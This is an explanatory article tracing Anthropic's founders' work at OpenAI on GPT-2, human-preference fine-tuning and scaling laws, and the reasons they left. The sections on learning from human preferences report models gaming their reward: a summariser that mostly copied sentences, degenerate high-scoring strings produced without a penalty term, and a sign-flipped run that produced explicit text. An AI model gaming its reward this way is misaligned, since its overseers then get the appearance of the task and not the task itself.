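# What Anthropic's founders contributed to GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws at OpenAI, and whether their departure spread that knowledge

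## Who were Anthropic's founders at OpenAI, and when did they leave?

A group of people who had just left OpenAI founded Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company best known for its language model Claude, in January 2021. OpenAI, which began as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015 and later released ChatGPT, had published two pieces of work in 2020 that changed the field: GPT-3, a far larger language model than any it had trained before, and measurements showing how predictably such models improve with size. Most of Anthropic's founders had worked on one or both. They may have taken with them know-how that OpenAI had largely to itself, or they may have taken little that a competent rival could not learn from the published papers.

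### Language models in brief

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Given the fragment "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If it gives "Paris" 80% and the text does continue with "Paris", the model's error on that token is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. If it had given "Paris" only 10%, the error would have been about 2.3. The loss is the average of these errors over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions.

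Training repeats this many times. After each batch of text, a program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its predictions, in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model processes billions of tokens. Grammar, facts and the course of an argument all help predict the next word, so a model that gets good at predicting it learns a good deal of each.

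Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Doubling either the model's size or the number of training tokens roughly doubles the compute. Researchers also measure compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

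All the GPT models are transformers (the "T" in the name), a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*. For each token, a GPT-style transformer calculates how relevant each earlier token is and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. It repeats this step through a stack of layers. During training it processes all the tokens in a passage at once, while the leading older designs processed them one after another. Processing tokens together suits chips built for parallel arithmetic, which made much larger models practical.

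### The founders

The people in the table below had quite different jobs at OpenAI, and not all of them trained models. Years with "about" are approximate.

| Founder | Joined OpenAI | Post | Main work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Mid-2016 | Research director, later vice-president of research | AI safety, then direction of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 work |
| Daniela Amodei | About 2018 | Manager; later vice-president of safety and policy | Engineering management, recruiting, co-leading the language project |
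| Jared Kaplan | About 2019 | Research consultant, while a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University | Scaling laws |
| Sam McCandlish | About 2018 | Researcher | Efficiency of large training runs, scaling laws |
| Tom Brown | About 2016; returned about 2018 | Research engineer | Engineering of GPT-3 |
| Ben Mann | About 2019 | Engineer | GPT-3 |
| Jack Clark | About 2016 | Policy director | Policy and public communication |
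| Chris Olah | About 2018 | Head of interpretability research | Working out what happens inside neural networks |

Daniela Amodei's job title at OpenAI is the least certain of the founders' titles. It comes from *Meet the father of Claude*, a blog post by the investment firm InterCapital, while press accounts of her time there focus more on her management of people and projects.

Anthropic has seven founders or eight, depending on whether Ben Mann is counted. The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) counts seven. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, the two Amodeis and "five other co-founders" control, through a company of their own, a single special share that carries 50.1% of the shareholder vote. Mann is not among the five. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will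 control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that, in a footnote to the same filing, Anthropic describes him as "often referred to as a co-founder" and as part of the company since its founding in January 2021. A spokesperson told the San Francisco Standard that calling him a co-founder was still fair.

Anthropic has been inconsistent for years about who counts as a co-founder. Dario Amodei spoke of seven co-founders in 2024, and a company video that December featured seven, but in October 2026, twelve days before the filing, Anthropic's announcement of its Singapore office referred to "cofounder Ben Mann". Mann belongs on the list for the purpose of tracing knowledge because he worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI and left with the group.

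Other OpenAI employees left around the same time as the founders, but accounts differ on how many. Singh writes in *Anthropic*, an article for the Indian magazine Open, that Dario Amodei and six colleagues marked their last day on a video call. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal* write that the two Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen" others, in a March 2026 reconstruction republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. These accounts could both be right if the founders left first and other colleagues followed within weeks. Amanda Askell, Tom Henighan, Danny Hernandez and Nicholas Joseph were among the OpenAI researchers who moved to Anthropic in its first year. Alex Kantrowitz, in a 2025 profile of Dario Amodei for the newsletter Big Technology, puts Anthropic's early staff at 15 to 20 people, so former OpenAI employees probably made up more than half of it.

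### From 2016 to January 2021

- **Mid-2016.** Dario Amodei joins OpenAI after ten months at Google. Before that he had worked on speech recognition at the Chinese search company Baidu, where he saw performance rise smoothly as models grew.
- **2017.** OpenAI, with a staff of about 60, dismisses between 10% and 20% of them, including one future co-founder of Anthropic.
- **Early 2018.** Elon Musk, until then the main funder, leaves OpenAI. Sam Altman takes over the leadership.
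- **June 2018.** OpenAI publishes the first GPT model, with 117 million parameters.
- **February 2019.** OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters. It withholds the full model until November, citing the risk of misuse.
- **July 2019.** Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment in OpenAI.
- **November 2019.** Altman tells the board that Dario Amodei, who had asked to become vice-president of research, will report directly to him.
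- **January 2020.** Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues publish *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, with formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data and its training compute.
- **May 2020.** OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper. The model has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. In June OpenAI opens paid access to it.
- **December 2020.** OpenAI announces that Dario Amodei is leaving.
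- **26 January 2021.** Anthropic comes into being.

Sources differ slightly on when the founders left. Palazzolo writes in *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, that all seven left in 2020, while Dina writes that Mann left with the rest of the group in 2021. A few weeks' difference matters less than how soon they left after GPT-3. They had just learned how to train such a model, and they left only seven months after the paper, before any other laboratory had published a model of the same size.

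### Why they left

Anthropic usually gives safety as the reason its founders left, and there is plenty of evidence of a real, long-standing disagreement. The *Journal* account in To Vima traces it to an argument in early 2016, before Dario Amodei had joined OpenAI. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's co-founders, thought the makers of AI should tell the whole American public what was coming. Amodei thought the government should hear first about sensitive matters, such as the speed of progress. In late 2017, Brockman suggested raising money by selling artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) to the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council. Amodei saw this as close to treason and considered resigning.

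Amodei grew more worried as the technology progressed. Jack Clark told Big Technology that Amodei assumed the technology would work, and that anyone who assumes this has to be concerned about safety. 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information, says that before GPT-3's training began, Amodei's safety team feared the model might reach the level of general intelligence, and that their concern delayed Microsoft's billion dollars by months. This account is second-hand and rests on a single report, so it needs confirmation.

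The dispute over "safety" was about who should control larger models, how openly to discuss them and when to release them. It was not about whether to keep building them, since Amodei's own team was doing so.

The *Journal* account also describes distrust of Altman. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could fire him if they thought he was doing a bad job. Some months after the November 2019 promotion, Altman called both Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of encouraging colleagues to send the board complaints about him, saying he had heard this from another executive. Daniela Amodei fetched the executive, who knew nothing about it, and Altman then denied having said it. The scene is damning if accurate, but To Vima's text names no source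 for it and includes no reply from OpenAI. Hagey and Jin interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, so some of their sources had a stake in how the events were portrayed.

Dario Amodei has made the same complaint on the record, telling Big Technology that a company's leaders "have to be trustworthy people" and that someone working for insincere leaders is "just contributing to something bad". OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company's decisions on partnerships, model releases and funding had since become standard across the industry, "including at Anthropic". That partly answers the safety complaint, since Anthropic also went on to sell access to its models and raise billions from large technology companies, but it doesn't address the question of honesty.

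There was also ordinary office politics, which both companies have reason to play down. After Alec Radford, the researcher behind the first GPT, showed that the approach worked, Brockman wanted to join the language project. Dario Amodei, by then research director, wanted to keep him off it. Dario's sister Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than accept Brockman. Dario told a staff meeting that Radford himself did not want to work with Brockman, which mortified Radford, and Brockman stayed off the project.

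Dario Amodei also felt that Altman played down his role, and he was angry in 2018 to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. Under the terms of his 2019 promotion, Altman promised him the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and Amodei agreed not to disparage projects he did not believe in. By March 2020 the executives were writing reviews of one another at Altman's request. In his, Brockman accused Daniela Amodei of using bureaucracy to get her way, and she rebutted the review point by point.

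The power struggle is hard to separate from the safety dispute because both involved the same decisions. According to Big Technology, OpenAI gave Dario Amodei 50% to 60% of its computing power for GPT-3, but he had no final say over when to release models, how to deploy them, whom to hire or how the company presented itself. He could have wanted a say in those decisions because he sincerely feared the technology or simply because he wanted to run the company, and some colleagues believed he wanted to run it. His secrecy added to their suspicion. 凤凰网 reports that he pressed for reviews of dangerous information and made much of his team's code and many of its message channels private, while OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share their research openly.

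Control seems to have become the sticking point by the last negotiation. Late in 2020 Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. According to the *Journal*, Amodei answered that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman. He did not ask for a pause in training or a change of research programme, at least in Hagey and Jin's account. In his final weeks he wrote a memo contrasting market companies, which do good by selling products, with public good companies, which do it through safety research and work on AI's wider dangers and benefits. He put the ideal mix at 75% public good and 25% market.

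Clark remembers the group leaving more from exhaustion than because of a falling-out. He told Big Technology that they were spending half their time trying to persuade other people at OpenAI and only half on the work. In January 2021 they set up a company that would train its own leading language models and publish what it learned, except for the models' core technical details.

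## What did they contribute to GPT-2?

The GPT line began with Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher. Radford, Karthik Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Ilya Sutskever described the first GPT in June 2018 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. None of the four went on to found Anthropic.

At the time, most language systems learned a task from examples that people had labelled for it, which were far scarcer than raw text. Radford's team trained a transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a smaller labelled dataset for one task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier researchers had often built a special network for each task, but Radford's team added little more than one small layer of new parameters. The fine-tuned models beat the best published results on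 9 of 12 tasks, including by 8.9 percentage points on a test of choosing the right ending for a short story.

The team also tested the model on four tasks before any fine-tuning and found that it could already do them to some extent. That side result became the main subject of the GPT-2 paper.

### A larger model and a better dataset

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) dropped fine-tuning. A translation system learns the probability of an output given an input, p(output | input). A general system also needs to know the task, p(output | input, task), and because people can state a task in words, it can be part of the text. Web pages also contain many unintended examples of tasks, such as when a writer quotes a French phrase and then gives the English. A model has to learn a little translation to predict such passages well.

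Because of this argument, the team needed a lot of varied text. The usual source, a huge scrape of the web called Common Crawl, contained too many unintelligible pages. The team instead collected pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with a score of at least 3 from other users. From 45 million links they extracted about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, called WebText. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it.

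GPT-2's network was close to GPT-1's, with small changes and twice the context (1,024 tokens). The team trained four sizes, the smallest of which matched GPT-1 in size. OpenAI later gave slightly higher parameter counts for the same models, so both sets of numbers are in use.

| Parameters in the paper | Later count | Layers | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
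| 117 million | 124 million | 12 | 35.1 | 46.0% | February 2019 |
| 345 million | 355 million | 24 | 15.6 | 55.5% | May 2019 |
| 762 million | 774 million | 36 | 10.9 | 60.1% | August 2019 |
| 1,542 million | 1,558 million | 48 | 8.6 | 63.2% | November 2019 |

LAMBADA tests how well a model guesses the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that people need a long stretch of context to get it right. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8.6 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between 8.6 equally likely words. The previous best was 99.8. The largest model beat the previous best accuracy of 59.2% only after the team added a filter that ruled out common function words as answers. Without the filter, it got 52.7%.

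All these results are zero-shot, meaning the model was not trained on the task. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a document, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, which were trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. People score about 89, and the best specialised system was close to that. Some of GPT-2's success was also shallow, because it often answered a "who" question with any name in the document.

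Other results were poor. GPT-2's summaries of news articles barely beat three sentences picked at random. Its translations from English into French were slightly worse than word-by-word substitution. Its ability to translate at all was surprising, since the team had deliberately removed non-English pages and could find only about 10 megabytes of French in WebText. Radford and colleagues judged the zero-shot performance "still far from use-able" in practice.

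The trend with size was more encouraging. On a set of factual questions, the largest model answered only 4.1% correctly, but that was 5.3 times as many as the smallest. All four models underfit WebText, so longer training would have lowered the loss. In *Improving AI* (2023), Dario Amodei told the investor Anjney Midha that GPT-2 was the moment he became convinced that scaling would work. He recalled giving the model five examples of English sentences with French translations and watching it attempt a sixth. The translation was terrible, and some people saw only a bot that translated badly, but Amodei thought the pattern would improve with size and went on to push for a far larger model. He was speaking four years later, as head of a company that sold such models, but the published scores match his memory of how bad the French was.

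### Who did the work

The GPT-2 paper has six authors: Radford, Jeffrey Wu, Rewon Child, David Luan, Dario Amodei and Sutskever. Only Amodei became an Anthropic founder. Radford and Wu share one mark for equal contribution, Amodei and Sutskever share another, and Radford is the corresponding author. In machine learning, first authors usually do most of the hands-on work and last authors usually supervise it. The paper has no statement of who did what, so this convention is the best guide to its division of labour.

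The GPT-2 paper's acknowledgements list Google employees who helped with training infrastructure, including Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. So even in early 2019, people outside OpenAI also knew how to train models like this.

Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, two more future founders, are not authors of the paper but are credited in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2 on 14 February. Daniela's role was managerial. To Vima does not say when she co-led the language project, but her name on the post suggests that she did so during the work on GPT-2. Clark worked on how OpenAI released the model. The other five founders on the list (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown, Mann and Olah) appear in neither the paper's credits nor the post's.

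### Why a safety team wanted larger language models

Dario Amodei's interest in language models grew partly out of a safety problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score, called the reward. Someone has to define the reward, and for many tasks, such as cleaning a table, nobody knows how to write a good formula for it. A program trained on a bad formula may score well while doing something its designers never wanted.

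*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with human judgement. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, were at OpenAI, and three were at DeepMind, a Google-owned laboratory and OpenAI's main rival, so the two laboratories shared this method from the start. The sixth, Tom Brown, who like Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, gave only a personal email address.

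The method runs as a loop. A program acts in a game or simulation, and a person watches two clips of it, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂).

With scores of 2 and 1, this comes to about 73%. The program then trains to earn a high score from the reward model, and the person judges new clips of its improved behaviour.

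The experiments covered eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. With 700 human comparisons, the programs did nearly as well on the robotics tasks as programs trained on the true reward. Atari was harder. Even with 5,500 comparisons, the program never got past the first level of Q*bert, although it beat the standard method on the driving game Enduro. The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. People had to judge less than 1% of what the programs did.

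Christiano and colleagues also found that the feedback had to continue during training. When they collected all of it at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies.

Teaching an AI to do a backflip is far from teaching it human values, which people mostly express in words. Amodei had also co-authored 2018 papers on two safety methods that depend on language. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. In amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of AI systems that handle parts of it. Both methods need a model that can hold a conversation, which GPT-1 could not do. Radford wanted a larger model to see what it could learn from text, and Amodei wanted one that people could give feedback to. Radford reportedly gathered the data while Amodei and other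 safety researchers trained successively larger models.

This makes it hard to sort the GPT-2 work into safety and capability research. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) called the work important from both perspectives. The safety motive was real, but it gave the researchers a reason to build a more capable model.

### Teaching GPT-2 from human preferences

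Ziegler and Stiennon's co-authors included Brown, Dario Amodei and Christiano from the 2017 paper, and Radford and Wu from the GPT-2 paper. They took the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and had it write four continuations of a text. Workers hired through the data company Scale AI chose the best one, and a reward model learned from their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusted GPT-2 to earn a high reward, which the team defined as

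R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the continuation, and r is the reward model's score. The original GPT-2 gives the continuation probability ρ, and the version being trained gives it probability π. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new version drifts from the original, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, a model trained to write cheerful text produced meaningless but high-scoring strings such as "easily easily easily!"

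Changing the model's style took little feedback. Human judges preferred continuations from the new model, trained on 5,000 comparisons, to the original's 88% of the time when the goal was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description.

The team used 60,000 comparisons to train the model to summarize. Judges preferred the new model's summaries to ones that people had written 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Yet the model had mostly learned to copy. In its news summaries, 98% of the sentences came straight from the article, and the judges rated the article's first three sentences even higher. The team had told the judges to mark down inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Copying did keep the summaries accurate. The team checked 30 news summaries from each model and found that 29 of the new model's were accurate, compared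 with 6 of the original's.

In one training run, a code change accidentally reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent text that the workers would rate as badly as possible. The researchers had told the workers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model was soon producing nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished.

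This experiment is probably the origin of the common mistake that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with RLHF. Big Technology, for example, describes OpenAI fine-tuning GPT-2 with human feedback to guide its values. But the GPT-2 that OpenAI announced and released was "trained simply to predict the next word". OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) appeared on 19 September, seven months after the announcement, and describes separate versions of the second-largest model, each adapted to a narrow task. OpenAI published the code and some fine-tuned versions of the smallest model as additions to the GPT-2 release. GPT-2's improvement over GPT-1 came from more data and more parameters.

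Amodei told Midha that he was a co-inventor of RLHF. He was an author of both papers, so the claim is fair if it means the modern form of the method. But Christiano and colleagues traced the basic approach to work published in 2012 and 2014. They made it work with large neural networks and far more complex behaviour, and Christiano was the first author of their paper.

### The staged release

OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper and the smallest model in February 2019. It withheld the three larger models, the dataset and the training code, saying that people could use a large model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It expected other researchers to be able to reproduce the work, but wanted to limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure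 that it is the right decision today".

Clark is one of seven people credited on the February post and one of eight on its May update, alongside Amanda Askell and Danny Hernandez, who also later moved to Anthropic. Clark and Askell also co-wrote *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's longer report on the release process. None of these credits shows who first proposed withholding the model or who made the final decision.

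The longer report also makes the plan look more settled than it was. It describes OpenAI as choosing a "staged release" over a full release in February, when OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its position in May and began to speak of a staged release. That month it published the second-smallest model and offered the two larger ones to selected research partners.

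Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. EFF, the American digital-rights group, argued that OpenAI had handled the matter badly whether or not the decision was right, and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2 (2019)*, a post on the site of the teaching group fast.ai, argued for release. It pointed out that the dispute was about scale, because OpenAI had already published a small version, and that OpenAI itself was not confident that the full model was dangerous. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that convincing fake text had never been so easy to produce, at a time when people relied on social media for the truth.

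In August OpenAI reported on the first six months. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Automatic detectors caught machine-written text with accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a useful detector would need at least 99.9%. More than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, five times the size of OpenAI's largest GPT-2 model. Several organisations had followed OpenAI's example and held back their own large models.

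So withholding the model did little to stop capable laboratories from building one, because the paper had already described the design and how to assemble the data. The delay did affect who could use a large model without training one, which was roughly all OpenAI had claimed the delay would do.

OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, and Synced (2019), a technology news site, listed the company's main observations from the nine months of staged release. One was that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". This was reassuring, but it was a weak test because the public had only had the three smaller models until that day, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The evidence is equally consistent with a staged release that prevented harm and a model that was never very dangerous. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release (2023)* notes that some researchers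 still recommended staged release.

### Did Dario Amodei lead GPT-2?

Dario Amodei led GPT-2 in the sense that a research director leads. To Vima describes "he and his team" launching GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Big Technology writes that he got directly involved in GPT-2. "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" gives him equal standing with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Amodei also supplied a safety team to help with the model and a reason for building it that Alec Radford did not have.

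Dario Amodei is more fairly described as one of two senior researchers who directed the work on GPT-2, which was part of Radford's research programme. Radford started that programme without him, was first author of both GPT papers (jointly with Wu on the second), and ran the language project with Daniela Amodei. Saying that Dario Amodei "led GPT-2" is misleading if it suggests that the model was his idea or mainly his work.

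## What did the scaling-law research find, and who did it?

Dario Amodei's confidence after GPT-2 was based on four models that improved as they grew. A small group at OpenAI then measured the trend over a far wider range of sizes and found that the loss falls along a smooth curve that a short formula describes well. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the measurements in January 2020 as *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Of OpenAI's major results in these years, this is the one most clearly due to Anthropic's founders. The paper's advice on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data was bad, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it two years later.

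The paper's ten authors stated who did what:

| Contribution | People |
|---|---|
| Led the research | Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish |
| Experiments with LSTMs, an older network design | Tom Henighan |
| Fast transformer code | Tom Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray, Alec Radford |
| Text datasets | Jeff Wu, Benjamin Chess, Alec Radford |
| Guidance throughout the project | Dario Amodei |

Both leaders of the research left OpenAI for Anthropic, as did Henighan, but of the six people who built the code and the datasets, only Brown became an Anthropic founder. Amodei provided guidance, so calling the scaling laws his would overstate his role. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also thanks Jack Clark and Chris Olah, two more future founders, for discussions and comments on drafts.

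### Compute and batch size

The group was already thinking about compute in May 2018, when Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published "AI and Compute" on OpenAI's website. The post estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. It did not estimate how much models would improve with more compute.

To use a huge budget, a laboratory also has to split the work across many chips. It usually does this by enlarging each batch of training examples and giving every chip a share. Beyond some size a larger batch stops helping, and in 2018 researchers mostly found that size by trial and error. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) worked out how to predict it in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*.

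Each batch gives an estimate of the gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters to lower the loss. With a very small batch the estimate is mostly noise, and doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress per step. With a very large batch the estimate is already almost exact, so doubling it wastes compute. The changeover comes roughly where noise and signal balance. A simple version of their measure, the gradient noise scale, is

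B_noise = tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, and tr(Σ) adds up how much each of its components varies from one training example to the next. If a step with a perfect gradient would lower the loss by ΔL_max, a step with a batch of size B lowers it by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B).

A batch equal to the noise scale therefore achieves half the maximum progress per step. A batch ten times larger achieves 91% of the maximum, less than twice the progress for ten times the compute. Over a whole training run, a batch size near the noise scale needs about twice the minimum steps and twice the minimum data, which is usually a good compromise.

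McCandlish and colleagues checked this on eight tasks, from recognizing handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, which is rough, but that batch size ranged from thousands of examples to millions across the tasks. All three named authors later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI's Dota team, including Greg Brockman, measured the game-playing programs. The paper lists Kaplan under both Johns Hopkins and OpenAI in December 2018, so he began working with the company slightly before 2019, the date that biographies give.

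### What Kaplan and colleagues measured

To study scaling laws, the team extended GPT-2's WebText dataset with links that Reddit users posted between January and October 2018. The new dataset, WebText2, had 20.3 million documents and about 23 billion tokens. The team trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

These parameter counts leave out the embeddings, the table in which a model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues excluded them because the trend looked much cleaner that way, but this choice later turned out to explain a good part of their mistake.

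The team also found that a network's shape hardly mattered when the number of parameters was held fixed. Researchers had put a lot of effort into choosing between many narrow layers and a few wide ones, but a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with GPT-2's 48 layers. Anyone planning a larger transformer could therefore worry much less about its shape and concentrate on its size.

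The network's general design did matter, as well as its size. Henighan's LSTMs, which carry a running summary of the text forward, predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but they fell behind on later tokens, where a model could draw on more of the preceding text.

The team tested the models on books, Wikipedia and a general scrape of the web to check whether they were improving only on the kind of page that Reddit users like. The loss on these texts was higher than on WebText2 by a roughly constant amount, and both losses fell in parallel as the models grew.

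### Three power laws

The main results are three formulas. Each one predicts the loss when a single resource is in short supply and the others are plentiful.

| Scarce resource | Predicted loss | Effect of doubling the resource |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | about 5% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | about 6% lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | about 3% lower |

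The large constants depend on how a program splits text into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents are more informative because they determine the percentage by which the loss falls with each doubling of a resource such as compute. In a power law, that percentage is the same for every doubling, so the gains never stop, but each requires twice as much of the resource as the last. The trend in compute held over eight orders of magnitude, and the team saw no sign of deviation at the upper end.

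The formula for parameters, loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076, gives an idea of what OpenAI could expect from a model much larger than GPT-2. It predicts a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and about 1.60 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 10 and 5.

That forecast is optimistic because it assumes unlimited text and training that continues until the model stops improving. For GPT-3's actual budget of about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the compute formula predicts a loss of about 1.76. Both figures come from extending the curve to a model more than a hundred times larger than any the team had measured. Still, they gave OpenAI an estimate to plan with, whereas GPT-2 had provided only four data points and a guess about the trend.

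The formulas did not predict whether a larger model with a loss of 1.76 would be able to translate, do arithmetic or learn a task from a few examples. Kaplan and colleagues said that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss led to better performance on useful tasks, and that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in ability.

### How to spend a fixed budget

Training a transformer takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

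C ≈ 6ND.

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the best trade-off and concluded that parameters should grow as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By their estimate, a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. With a thousand times the compute, it should use about 155 times the parameters and only 6.5 times the text.

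The team reasoned that, because larger models learn more from each token, a laboratory should train a very large model and stop early, when its loss is still about 10% above its eventual level. They calculated that this approach would need 2.7 times the parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss as the common practice of training a smaller model to within about 2% of its final loss.

The earlier work on batch sizes made the plan more attractive, because the largest useful batch grows as models improve. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that almost all the additional text could go into larger batches, while the number of training steps grew only as C^0.03, where C is the computing budget. A laboratory with enough chips could therefore train a much better model in hardly any more time. Kaplan and colleagues summed up their advice as "Big models may be more important than big data."

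The team's own formulas eventually contradict each other. Under the C^0.27 rule, data grows so slowly that the compute formula comes to predict a lower loss than the data formula allows. The two curves cross at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, though the team thought each figure could be off by a factor of ten. They concluded that their laws must fail by that point, and speculated that the loss there, about 1.7, might be close to the true unpredictability of human language, which no model could get below. In hindsight, the crossing looks more like a result of the rule giving models too little text. It was also not very far away, since GPT-3 used more than a third of the compute at the crossing point.

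### Images, video and code

In the group's last months at OpenAI, its members tested whether the pattern held beyond language. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers on images, video, images paired with text, and mathematical problems. The loss again fell smoothly as model size and compute increased. They also added a constant to the formula to represent the part of the data that no model can predict. Kaplan and colleagues' earlier formula had no such constant, so it implied that the loss could eventually reach zero.

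The best model size for a given compute budget also followed a power law, with nearly the same exponent for every kind of data. This seemed to strongly support the allocation rule. When the team fine-tuned its image models to classify pictures, classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on generating images had levelled off, which bears on whether small improvements in loss are worth the extra compute.

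*Scaling Laws for Transfer*, by Hernandez, Kaplan, Henighan and McCandlish, came out in February 2021, just after Anthropic's founding. They pre-trained models on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and calculated how much more Python a model without the pre-training would have needed to do as well. This saving in data also followed a power law, and it grew with model size. Pre-training helped most when there was little code to learn from.

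### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revisited the allocation question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Most had more than 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan and colleagues' models had fewer than 100 million.

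They estimated the best split in several ways. In one set of runs they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another they fixed nine budgets and tried a range of sizes with each. A model that was too small or too large did worse, so the results for each budget formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best size. Finally, they fitted all their runs with one formula:

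L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself. The next term is the penalty for using a finite model, and the last is the penalty for training it on finite text.

| Estimate | Parameters grow as | Tokens grow as |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | C^0.73 | C^0.27 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | C^0.50 | C^0.50 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | C^0.49 | C^0.51 |
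| Hoffmann and colleagues, fitted formula | C^0.46 | C^0.54 |

All three of DeepMind's estimates imply that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model roughly three times larger on roughly three times as much text.

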